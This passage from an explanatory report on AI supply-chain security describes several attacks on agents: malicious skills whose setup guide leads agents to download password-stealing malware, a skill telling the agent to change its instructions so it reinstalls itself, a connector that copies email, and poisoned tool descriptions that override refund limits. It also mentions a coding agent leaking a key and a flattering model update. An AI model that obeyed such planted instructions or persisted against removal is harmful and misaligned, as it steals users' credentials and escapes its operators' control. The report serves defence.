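A larger registry, skills.sh, lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Authors keep and maintain their skills in their own GitHub repositories, according to skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An author can therefore change a skill after people have started to trust it.

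Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack from July 2026. On 2 July the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a very similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to them. Anyone who had checked the skills when they were first listed would have found nothing wrong.

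Even after the change, the main file of each skill described only legitimate work. It included an instruction to open the setup guide if Paperclip wasn't available, and the guide contained a command that downloaded and ran a program to steal passwords and keys. The guide also described this as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a warning against the genuine package. Splitting instructions into several files is normal because it keeps the model's input short, so the structure would not have looked suspicious.

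Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, and skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs stresses that this is a total across several skills and not a number of users, and the way skills.sh counts makes the true number of victims very uncertain:

- skills.sh's *Privacy* page explains that the installation program reports every install, and that the site removes duplicates only within the same hour. One computer could therefore count many times.
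- The total includes the days before 11 July, when the skills were harmless. If installs had arrived at a steady rate, about a fifth would fall in that period.
- On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six listed skills had 46,600 together, almost exactly six times as many. People or programs probably installed all six at once. The later total would then represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set.
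- An install did not have to end in theft. At first, the agent also had to open the setup guide and follow it, or the user had to run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. On 30 July the attacker made the malware start automatically when someone installed that copy.

The attacker may also have inflated the counters, as the attackers behind the ClawHub campaign did. The number cannot be compared with ClawHub's own figures, because ClawHub now counts each logged-in user once per skill, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*.

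The same attacker also published two infected packages on PyPI. Researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. PyPI has had years to attract people who examine every new package, while skill registries are young. A scanner built to find malicious code may also not flag a setup guide written in plain English.

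Zenity (2026) reports finding dozens of other malicious skills, including one with more than 250,000 installs that went unnoticed for several months. Another contained text directing the agent to change its permanent instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Zenity sells security products for agents, but its account of the Paperclip skills includes dates and file changes that others can check.

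### A malicious email connector

Connectors can become malicious in the same way. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service, had begun blind-copying every message to its developer, who had no connection with Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that copied the messages. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

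This attack needed no hidden instructions. The model used the connector to send an email, and the recipient got it. A firewall would not have helped much, because the stolen copies left through Postmark along with the legitimate mail. Staying on an older version of the connector would have prevented the theft, as would a rule at the mail service limiting who could receive messages.

### Zones and conduits

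The IEC 62443 standards already have a method for limiting what one compromised component can do to the others. Niemann (2025) explains it in *IEC 62443 from the planner's and operator's point of view*, a white paper for the equipment maker ABB. The planner divides the plant's network into separate parts called zones, for example with firewalls. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones. The planner assesses the risk for every zone and conduit, sets a target security level for each, and gets the operator's approval.

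Zones can be nested, so that an intruder who gets through one boundary still faces the next. In Niemann's example, the outermost boundary is the factory fence and the company firewall. Inside that boundary, a production building has its own entry control and a second firewall. The innermost boundary is a locked cabinet and encrypted or signed messages between the devices.

The standards also distinguish the level a product can reach when configured correctly from the level the finished system achieves. The unused signature check at the Polish wind farms is an example. The same gap exists when an AI client can ask for confirmation before each action but the integrator has set it to approve everything.

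Treating connections as objects to review is perhaps the most useful part of the method. The private mobile network in Poland was a conduit between the wind farm and the heating plant, whether or not it appeared on a plan. In an AI system, the model can be such a conduit. If an agent can read both a public inbox and the payroll system, text from the inbox can influence what the agent does in the payroll system, even if no cable or program connects the two directly.

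For the shop, the order system and the payment account should be separate zones with strict limits on what may enter. The model belongs in the least trusted zone, with the customers' messages, because any text in its input could have changed its behaviour. The order system and the payment account therefore have to check every request from the model as if a stranger had sent it.

### Safety systems independent of the controller

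Plants with dangerous processes go further by adding a separate safety system. An ordinary controller might keep the pressure in a tank steady, while the safety system monitors the same tank and shuts the process down if the pressure gets too high. *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* (Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb, 2022) argues that the two systems should share as little as possible, and objects to products that combine both in one device to save money.

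Their argument rests on what happens when both depend on the same part. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the two share a processor, and one in ten of the controller's failures also disables the safety system. The yearly chance of an accident becomes:

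$$0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 0.011$$

That is about once in 92 years, or eleven times as often, although each system is as reliable as before when considered alone.

Many AI systems combine the two functions without anyone having decided to. If the software firm writes "never refund more than €200 without approval" in the model's instructions, it relies on the model to enforce a limit on itself. A poisoned tool description that takes over the model can also make it ignore that limit. The firm should enforce the limit in a separate program between the model and the payment company.

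Donnelly and colleagues list five things that a safety system should not share with the controller. Each has a fairly natural counterpart in a program that limits refunds.

| What should be separate | In a plant | In the refund limiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power supply | The safety system has its own | The program runs on a different server from the assistant |
| Cabling | It has its own wires | It controls the only route to the payment company |
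| Sensors and actuators | It has its own pressure gauge and valve | It gets the price from the shop's order database, whatever amount the model states |
| Logic | It has its own processor | It applies fixed rules in ordinary code, without a model |
| Memory | It stores its own data | It keeps a running total of refunds that the assistant can't change |

Donnelly and colleagues also count it as a weakness if the same person operates both systems. An account that can update the shop's assistant should not be able to raise the refund limit. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker needed only one stolen token to switch off a restriction on the release system.

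The comparison works well for refunds because the program can check an amount against an order, and because delaying a refund for a few days does little harm. It is weaker for an agent that writes emails, because no simple check can detect whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret. It is also weaker for an agent that manages something urgent, because there may be no safe way to stop it.

### Limits for the customer-service assistant

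The firm could combine these ideas in six limits. Each stops a particular action and leaves others possible.

| Limit | How the firm would apply it | What it stops | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate credentials | Each plugin has its own key, and the model sees neither | A malicious order plugin paying a refund with the other plugin's key | Its text can still persuade the model to ask for a refund |
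| Least privilege (no more access than the job needs) | The order search covers only the logged-in customer, and refunds go only to the original card | Someone reading a neighbour's address or sending a refund to another card | An undeserved refund on the attacker's own order |
| Sandboxing | Plugin code runs in isolation from the rest of the server | A plugin stealing the gateway library's access keys | Misuse of data that the plugin needs for its work |
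| Fixed versions | The firm approves one version of the code and the tool descriptions, and compares later ones with it | A harmless plugin turning malicious in an update | Anything harmful that was there from the start |
| Restricted network routes | The order plugin can connect only to the order system | The plugin sending customers' details to its maker | Details leaving by an allowed route, such as the assistant's answers |
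| Human approval | An employee approves refunds above €200 | A large refund triggered by the hidden kettle rule | Many refunds of €199 |

Fixed versions and sandboxing offer much less protection against a plugin that runs on its maker's computers. The firm can detect a new description, but the maker can change the code at any time without changing the description. The firm therefore has to rely on limiting the data it sends to the plugin and the actions it accepts in return.

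Code outside the model also has to enforce least privilege, for instance by taking the customer's identity from her login. If the model fills in the customer number, an attacker can try to make it fill in someone else's.

A plugin's description of itself can't replace any of these limits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the client can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. The MCP post warns that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. It recommends sandboxes and network controls when someone needs a guarantee.

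### Effects and costs

Of these limits, approval has the most obvious drawback, which is that it takes employees' time. Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a day, 20 of them above €200, and an employee needs three minutes to check one. Checking only the large ones takes an hour a day, but checking all 400 would take 20 hours. That is the work of two or three full-time employees, who would probably start approving refunds without reading them.

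The firm can handle the small refunds more cheaply by capping their daily total. If the other 380 average €40, they normally total €15,200. A program that holds further payments once the total reaches €20,000 would limit the loss on an average day to about €4,800. It would also delay honest customers' refunds on an unusually busy day.

A more ambitious defence uses software outside the model to separate instructions from data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside text. A second model extracts facts from that text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with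 provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Seven percentage points is a modest loss in return for a guarantee, but the guarantee has limits. False information in a document can still appear in the answer. The design also depends on the person making the request being trustworthy, and in the shop's case that person is a customer who may be the attacker. The shop would therefore still need the refund limiter.

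The evidence for restricting network routes is less formal. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among ten practitioners from eight organisations about cutting off a build system's outgoing connections once it has downloaded the packages it needs. The participants considered this more reliable than reputation scores for packages. This is their opinion, not a measured result, but the reasoning is sound because malware that steals a key can't send it anywhere without a connection.

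Users can also test a skill in isolation before installing it. Zenity offers a free service that runs a skill with a live agent in a sandbox, gives it fake passwords to find, and records what happens. This can expose a command that the skill downloads only when it runs. It would not have caught the Paperclip skills before 11 July, because there was no malicious behavior to detect yet.

Users often don't turn on the limits available to them. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol post. Some of the others presumably need to make changes.

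### The case for broad access

A serious objection to these limits is that agents are useful because they have broad access. An agent that can read email but not answer it saves its owner less time. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* makes the related point that agents are useful because they follow instructions, and that attackers exploit this. The Model Context Protocol post reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation requests as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes.

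The objection is weak in the shop's case because its assistant has only a few jobs, and none of them requires access to every customer's orders or a key that can issue unlimited refunds. Industrial controllers also have limited jobs; a pump controller, for example, doesn't need to contact the payroll system.

It is much stronger for a personal assistant. Someone who asks an agent to rearrange a trip may want it to read email, check a calendar, search the web and pay for a ticket. Together, these abilities include all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the user can't say in advance which websites the agent will need. Removing any one ability would prevent the agent from doing some of the work.

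One compromise is to change the limits during the task. The agent can search the web freely, but once text from a stranger has entered the conversation, the client requires the user's approval before anything leaves the computer. The user gets fewer requests than if every action needed approval. But an agent that reads email will encounter text from strangers almost immediately, so some users would get only slightly fewer requests.

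In May 2026, CISA (2026) and cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. TinyFish, a company that writes about agents, quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. Reversibility is probably the easiest of these to reconcile with broad access. A programming agent can have complete freedom in a copy of a project if the copy contains no real passwords and someone reviews the changes before they reach the original. A payment or a sent email can't be confined to a copy, so requiring approval is most worth the interruption for those actions.

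## Hosted models and remote access by suppliers

The software firm can limit the refunds the shop's assistant pays, but it has much less control over a model that another company runs. That company can change or replace the model at any time, and it can read the customers' messages. Plants have a similar problem with suppliers that connect to their equipment remotely to maintain it.

### Remote maintenance in a plant

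*Prioritize Vendor Cybersecurity* (O'Brien and Houser, 2023) reports that makers of control systems increasingly ask for a connection into the plant. Some connections only collect readings, while others let the supplier change settings. An operator may agree to a connection in return for faster help, but some suppliers of packaged equipment make a permanent one a condition of the warranty. The plant usually can't enforce its own security rules at the supplier's end. One supplier's system may also connect to hundreds of customers, so an attacker who breaks into it could reach all of them.

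CPNI's *Manage Third Party Risks* (2015), a British government guide, advises the operator to keep control of a supplier's remote connection, open it only for agreed purposes, set a time limit and monitor what the supplier does. In the guide's invented example, a railway company allows only named people to do specific jobs. It also warns that suppliers may offer large discounts for remote support, and says that nobody should add a modem without the operator's permission. Contractors at American waterworks seem to have added modems without such permission.

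If a supplier needs four hours of access a month, opening the connection only for those hours keeps it closed more than 99% of the time. An attacker already inside the supplier's network could still wait for the next session, so the operator also has to monitor what happens during it.

O'Brien and Houser suggest unplugging connections that can change settings, or blocking their traffic, when nobody is using them. The controller normally keeps running its program without the supplier.

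### What the customer of a hosted model controls

A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers. The customer's program sends a prompt over the Internet and gets the answer back. If the customer closes that connection, the assistant stops working.

| | Maintenance connection into a plant | Hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the supplier has access | When the operator opens the connection, unless the warranty requires a permanent one | Always |
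| What the supplier can read | Whatever the connection reaches | Every prompt and answer |
| Who decides on changes | The operator, if it supervises the work | The supplier, though some let customers choose a dated version |
| What remains after disconnection | A working controller and its backups | The customer's own prompts, logs and test results |

The firm in the example is somewhere in between. It downloaded its base model and fine-tuned it, so it has a copy of the weights and rents only the machines. If it had a dispute with the hosting company, it could move the weights to another host. It could not do this with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not give customers the weights.

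### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model's name can work like the "latest" label on a software package. The customer's program keeps requesting the same name, and the supplier decides which version runs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that suppliers can replace a hosted model on their own authority, while the customer's system may depend on undocumented behavior of the old model. For instance, the shop's order plugin might expect only an order number, so its search would fail if a new version added a polite sentence. A version that applied the refund rules more generously would be worse, because no error message would appear.

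The best-known evidence of such changes dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-4, which is now long obsolete. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same questions to its March and June versions. In the first version of their paper, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that could not do the mathematics would get full marks if it always answered "prime" and none if it always answered "not prime". The test therefore showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

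Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of non-primes. On this balanced test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, the figures that Cesarano and Monperrus quote. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the June result is still consistent with such a model, but the March result is not. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. That change in behaviour could break a customer's product as easily as a lost ability could.

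Cesarano and Monperrus add that users could not select the earlier version. This was true on the ChatGPT website, but OpenAI offered both versions to programmers under dated names, which let the researchers compare them.

### Withdrawal of old versions

A dated model name protects the customer only while the supplier keeps that version running. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its programming model Codex three days' notice that it would switch the model off, but kept it available to researchers after they complained.

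Suppliers may withdraw an old model because it occupies processors that could serve a newer one, or because it has faults they no longer want to repair. Customers must then test the new model, rewrite instructions that worked only with the old one and perhaps repeat the fine-tuning. All customers of a hosted model lose it on the same day, whereas a plant with a discontinued controller can buy spare parts and replace it years later, at a convenient time.

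### Cheaper models sold under the same name

Many companies host models with freely downloadable weights, and they compete on price. A dishonest host can save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, or a compressed version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, whose 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Storing them at 8 bits halves that, and the 70-billion-weight version needs only 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. Customers may not notice the substitution, because they see only the answers and all of these models write fluently.

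If the customer or an auditor can run a genuine copy, it can compare the two. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. For each prompt, the auditor might get one answer from the host and 99 from the genuine copy, give every answer a numerical score, and note where the host's answer ranks. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If they differ, the host's answers tend to collect in certain parts of the ranking. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far *n* ranks are from an even spread:

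$$W^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-u_{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here *u*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank, as a fraction between 0 and 1. With an honest host, *W*² exceeds about 0.46 5% of the time, so an auditor who uses that threshold has a 5% chance of falsely accusing an honest host. The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-9b and a 4-bit version of it, varying the share of answers that came from the 4-bit version.

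The choice of prompts matters because a host that recognises audit prompts can send them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also considers hosts that substitute another model for a random subset of requests, or that withhold information a test needs.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many queries an auditor needs when the host diverts only some requests to a cheaper model. The same calculation applies to tests that might miss a backdoor's trigger. If the host diverts 10% of requests and 20% of the cheaper model's answers look suspicious, each query has a 2% chance of returning one of those suspicious answers. The auditor then needs about 150 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

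A genuine model can also give suspicious answers. The study used a false-positive floor of about 5%. If 5% of genuine answers look suspicious, an honest host would produce seven or eight of them in 150 queries on average. The auditor then has to show that the rate is higher than 5%, which takes far more queries. The table's figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the fraud.

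| Share of requests diverted | Suspicious answers (5% with an honest host) | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | About 46 |
| 50% | 12.5% | About 145 |
| 10% | 6.5% | About 2,600 |

It is therefore fairly easy to catch a host that cheats on every request, but not one that cheats only occasionally. The 20% figure is an assumption. In the study's experiments, which included a small Qwen model at 16 and 4 bits, how easily compression could be detected depended on the model and the questions. Small changes to the setting that controls randomness went undetected, which is useful because an honest host may adjust it.

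These tests work only for models that the auditor can also run. A customer who suspects that a closed model has changed can compare today's answers with last month's, but has no genuine copy of the model and so cannot confirm whether it changed.

### Leaks at hosting companies

Between July and November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services to find out who was reading them. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login details, known as canary tokens. If someone used one of the fake Amazon keys, the researchers could trace it to the original prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the prompts exposed three breaches at hosting companies and cases where privacy settings were ignored.

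The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three companies had known about its breach. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. The host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived.

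Some of the stolen prompts carried the "zero data retention" setting, which is an instruction to the host not to store them. The setting does not stop an intruder from copying a prompt on its way in.

The method is good at proving that someone read a prompt, because each key appeared in only one request. An unused key is much weaker evidence that a prompt is safe, since a thief may copy prompts and never try the keys. An opened link also proves less than a used key. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports an explanation from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, even when the requests had the no-retention setting. MiniMax switched the system off for the affected traffic and found no other disclosure of prompts in the requests it checked.

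Together AI, a large American host, confirmed in *Security event* (2026) that some of the prompts customers sent to its shared service in June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then published a key to that repository in the company's public code, and someone used it to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' fake credentials. A customer could have inspected the model, the contract and the encryption of the connection without learning that the company kept a copy of its prompts for testing.

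The leak may also be at a company the customer has never dealt with. In November, a breach at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that Notion had chosen, exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in Notion's popular note-taking program, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

Resellers lengthen the chain further. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many hosts. The Hacker News describes another gateway that quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace where individuals sold cheap access to models and some sellers recorded the prompts. One seller, using a home connection in France, tried passwords found in two of the prompts. Prompts sent to American hosts of a Chinese laboratory's models also reached the laboratory's link scanner, so choosing an American host would not have kept an integrator's data away from China.

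OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts offer particular models. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It notified the customers who might be affected and plans to run similar tests continuously.

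The software firm could plant its own canaries, such as a fake key in an invented support conversation. It should also keep real passwords out of prompts. Some hosts use hardware that shields prompts from the host's staff and certifies which code is running, but this protection also has limits. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) admits that an intruder could have observed requests on one of the company's servers, including those made in confidential mode.

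### Servers left open to the Internet

An integrator can avoid hosting companies by running a model itself, but it then has to secure the server, and many people don't. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. Mysterium sells VPNs, so it benefits from alarming figures about open servers. Strangers also couldn't necessarily use the other 98%, because a server can answer a scan without a login and still require a key before it runs the model. Researchers may have set up some of the endpoints as decoys.

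Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) covers only Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* gives a figure nearly fifteen times as high for the same program. A one-day scan will find fewer servers than a count that adds up addresses over months. Exposure is probably rising, since Censys found that exposed AI tools had increased by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

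On 10 November, the security company Rapid7 checked the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of them, or 55%, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Some servers had models loaded from unnamed Internet addresses. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can use, copy and add models, so an intruder could presumably put an altered model under the name that the owner's program requests.

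By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer. Once someone changes that setting, remote users can connect without logging in. LeakIX reports that the developers repeatedly declined to add a login and told users to put a separate program in front of the server. That is reasonable for experts, but it leaves protection to whoever installs the server. A stranger who finds an exposed server can use its processors for free and may be able to do more. SC Media reports that 48% of the exposed Ollama hosts in one study could call tools, which might let a stranger run code or reach other systems.

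Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the Internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Leaving that key in place is the same mistake as leaving a water controller's factory password at 1111, except that the gateway may hold keys to several paid AI services.

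### One repair for every customer

A major advantage of hosting is that the supplier can repair a model or its software once for all its customers. NEAR AI's intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on servers. NEAR AI had fixed the flaw and restored its service by 9 November, the day after the intruder could have observed live requests, and its customers had nothing to install. A company running SGLang on its own machines had to learn of the flaw and install the fix itself. An industrial plant may wait years for both new firmware and a convenient shutdown.

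Mistakes in updates to hosted models also spread quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company began withdrawing the update within days, but people around the world had already used it. Customers can avoid such changes by staying on an old version, but they then have to wait longer for fixes.

For a small shop without security staff, using a careful host is probably safer than running its own server. Its own server would avoid several hosting risks, but the shop would have to keep it closed and up to date, and the Rapid7 scan suggests that many owners fail to do this. The case for hosting is weaker for a hospital or a bank, which has more to lose from a leaked prompt and can pay people to look after the server.

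### Fixed versions, regular tests and local copies

The firm can protect itself in three main ways. It can use version pinning, which means always requesting one exact version of the model. It can run regression tests, which repeat the same questions to check whether the answers have changed. It can also keep a local copy of a model and run it on its own machines.

| Failure | Pinned version | Regression tests | Local copy |
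| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent change | Prevents it if the supplier keeps its promise | Can detect it | Prevents it |
| Withdrawal | Delays it at best | Help the firm choose a replacement | Prevents it |
| Cheaper substitute | Does nothing against a dishonest host | Detect it if the answers get noticeably worse | Prevents it |
| Leak at the host | No effect | No effect | Removes the host, but the firm's own server could leak |
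| Server left open | No effect | No effect | Makes this the firm's problem |

Pinning a model version may not keep everything that affects its answers the same, since the supplier can keep the weights and still change hidden instructions, filters or the software that runs the model. Customers of a gateway also have to pin the host, because two hosts may run the same model differently. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to endpoints labeled no-retention, though the Dragos results show that the label is not a guarantee.

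Regression tests need many conversations to detect a small decline reliably. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of test conversations correctly and a silent change reduces this to 90%. With 200 conversations before and 200 after, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 each time, it is about 4.3, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm also has to set the alarm threshold carefully, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The tests should include refund requests that the assistant ought to refuse, and should run with the payment plugin disconnected.

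The firm should run these tests while it stays on the old version and again before it moves to a new one. If the old version is still available, the firm can send the same conversations to both versions and read the ones they handle differently. A drop in quality is then much easier to trace than if the firm had changed the model, the instructions and the order plugin on the same day.

A local copy gives the firm the most control, but is possible only when the developer releases the weights. The cheapest complete machine among Dragos's examples costs $6,950, according to the Chinese summary. For most teams, Dragos considers self-hosting suitable only for their most sensitive work. The firm can get part of the benefit for much less by storing its weights, adapter and fine-tuning data while a host runs the model. It could then change hosts, or rent a machine for an afternoon to check whether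 the host is running the right model.

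## What inventories, signatures and provenance records prove

When the software firm stores an exact version of a model or package, that version can come with records that identify the file or its publisher, list its ingredients, or describe how it was made. Each record proves something narrow, and buyers can easily mistake it for proof of something broader. LiteLLM's October release, for example, came out of the official pipeline signed even though it had been tampered with.

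| Record | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File hash | Is this copy identical to the file the hash came from? | Was that file safe? |
| Publisher's signature | Did someone with the publisher's key or account sign this file? | Was it really the publisher, and is the file safe? |
| SBOM (software bill of materials) | Which software parts does its author list? | Is the list complete, and do the parts have undiscovered flaws? |
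| AIBOM (an SBOM extended to models and datasets) | Which models and datasets does its author list? | Is the list true, and what did the model learn from the data? |
| Build attestation | Which build system made this file, and from which source code? | Had anyone tampered with the code or the build system? |
| Training attestation | Which program and data produced these weights? | Was the data poisoned? |

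Suppose the firm had all six for the shop's assistant, and someone at the data company had added the kettle conversations. The dataset's hash would match, because the data company calculated it after the change. The data company's signature would be genuine. The AIBOM would list the right dataset, and the training attestation would be accurate, because the firm did train on that dataset.

The records work much better against other attacks. If an intruder at the hosting company swapped the weights, their hash would no longer match the recorded one. A package uploaded with a stolen registry password would lack a build attestation from the official pipeline, so an installer that required one would reject it.

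### Hashes and signatures

The joint government advice in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* warns that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made to data before it was published.

Plants have the same problem with firmware. *OT Supply Chain Trust*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that if attackers take over a manufacturer's build server, their malicious firmware passes every cryptographic check. It cites SolarWinds, where attackers altered network management software before the company signed and distributed it. A working signature check would still have helped at the Polish wind farms, where the corrupted firmware did not come from the manufacturer.

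The main signing scheme for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It can sign with a stored key or through Sigstore, a free signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, and a public log records the identity and the signature. The publisher has no long-lived key to lose and can search the log for signatures it did not make. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign as the publisher.

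NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that servers downloading a model do not check the signature unless someone sets up the check manually. Without that check, the signature does not protect the server. Red Hat ships a tool that checks the signature before the model starts.

Publishers also often sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), so an attacker can alter those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this. It would not stop someone like the creator of the Mir2k models, who could sign the malicious templates too.

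*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every fine-tuning or compression produces a new file that needs a new signature. The largest models exceed a terabyte. At an assumed two gigabytes a second, hashing one to check its signature takes more than eight minutes, an inconvenient delay for a company that wants to start extra servers quickly. For the shop's assistant, the developer's signature covers only the base model. The firm has to sign the fine-tuned version itself, and the shop has only the firm's word that this version was made from the developer's model.

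### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a program was made. The in-toto framework produces one for each step, such as compiling or packaging, listing the files that went in and came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can rely on these statements. The lowest build level requires only that a statement exist, while the highest requires an isolated build service to sign it with a key that the build job cannot reach.

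Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move the problem elsewhere, because the buyer now has to trust whoever signs the statement. This is true, but the move can still be worthwhile because a few well-guarded build services are easier to protect than thousands of developers' laptops.

At the industry meeting that Rahman and colleagues reported, many of the ten practitioners were unsure how to interpret the SLSA levels or apply them to their own systems. They also found it hard to verify large volumes of statements and to establish which process had run a build. Some suggested extending attestation to AI by covering individual training steps.

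### Government guidance and formats for bills of materials

SPDX and CycloneDX are the dominant inventory formats. Both are open, machine-readable standards that now have fields for models and datasets. Governments have concentrated on what the inventories should contain.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency and partners from many countries published in July, replaces an American list from 2021. It adds hashes, licences and the SBOM author's signature, and includes indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should say whether it is unknown or withheld.

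The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. It also allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, and a supplier could count a model's weights among those files. An ordinary SBOM for the shop's assistant might therefore list thousands of packages but omit the weights, which largely determine what the assistant does.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled much of this gap in May with its own voluntary minimum elements for AI. The elements fall into seven categories: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The Working Group considered a field for how much an AI system can decide by itself but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. The shop's bill would therefore show that the assistant exchanges data with a payment company, but it would have no separate field for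 how large a refund the assistant can pay without approval.

### A sample entry for the assistant

This shortened entry uses some of the G7 fields and CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld. The names and hashes are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model name and version | shop-assistant 1.4 |
| Model producers | The software firm (fine-tuning) and the base model's developer |
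| Model hash | SHA-256: 9c41…e07b |
| Predecessor | The developer's base model, version 2.0; any earlier parents **unknown** |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Support conversations, March delivery |
| Fine-tuning dataset's hash | SHA-256: 51d2…a8f3 |
| Fine-tuning dataset's provenance | The data company; how it produced the conversations **unknown** |
| Base model's datasets | "Public web text and licensed sources"; names **withheld** |
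| Base model's dataset hashes | **Withheld** |
| Base model's data filtering | **Withheld** |

The firm can complete the rows about its own work in a few minutes. It needs its suppliers' help to fill in the rest, which cover the stages where poisoning could have happened. It could at least ask the data company whether a model wrote the conversations, and record the answer.

Even in a complete inventory row, the hash of the support conversations only lets an investigator confirm months later that the firm still has the exact file it trained on. It doesn't show whether the conversations were suitable for training.

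### How complete AIBOMs are

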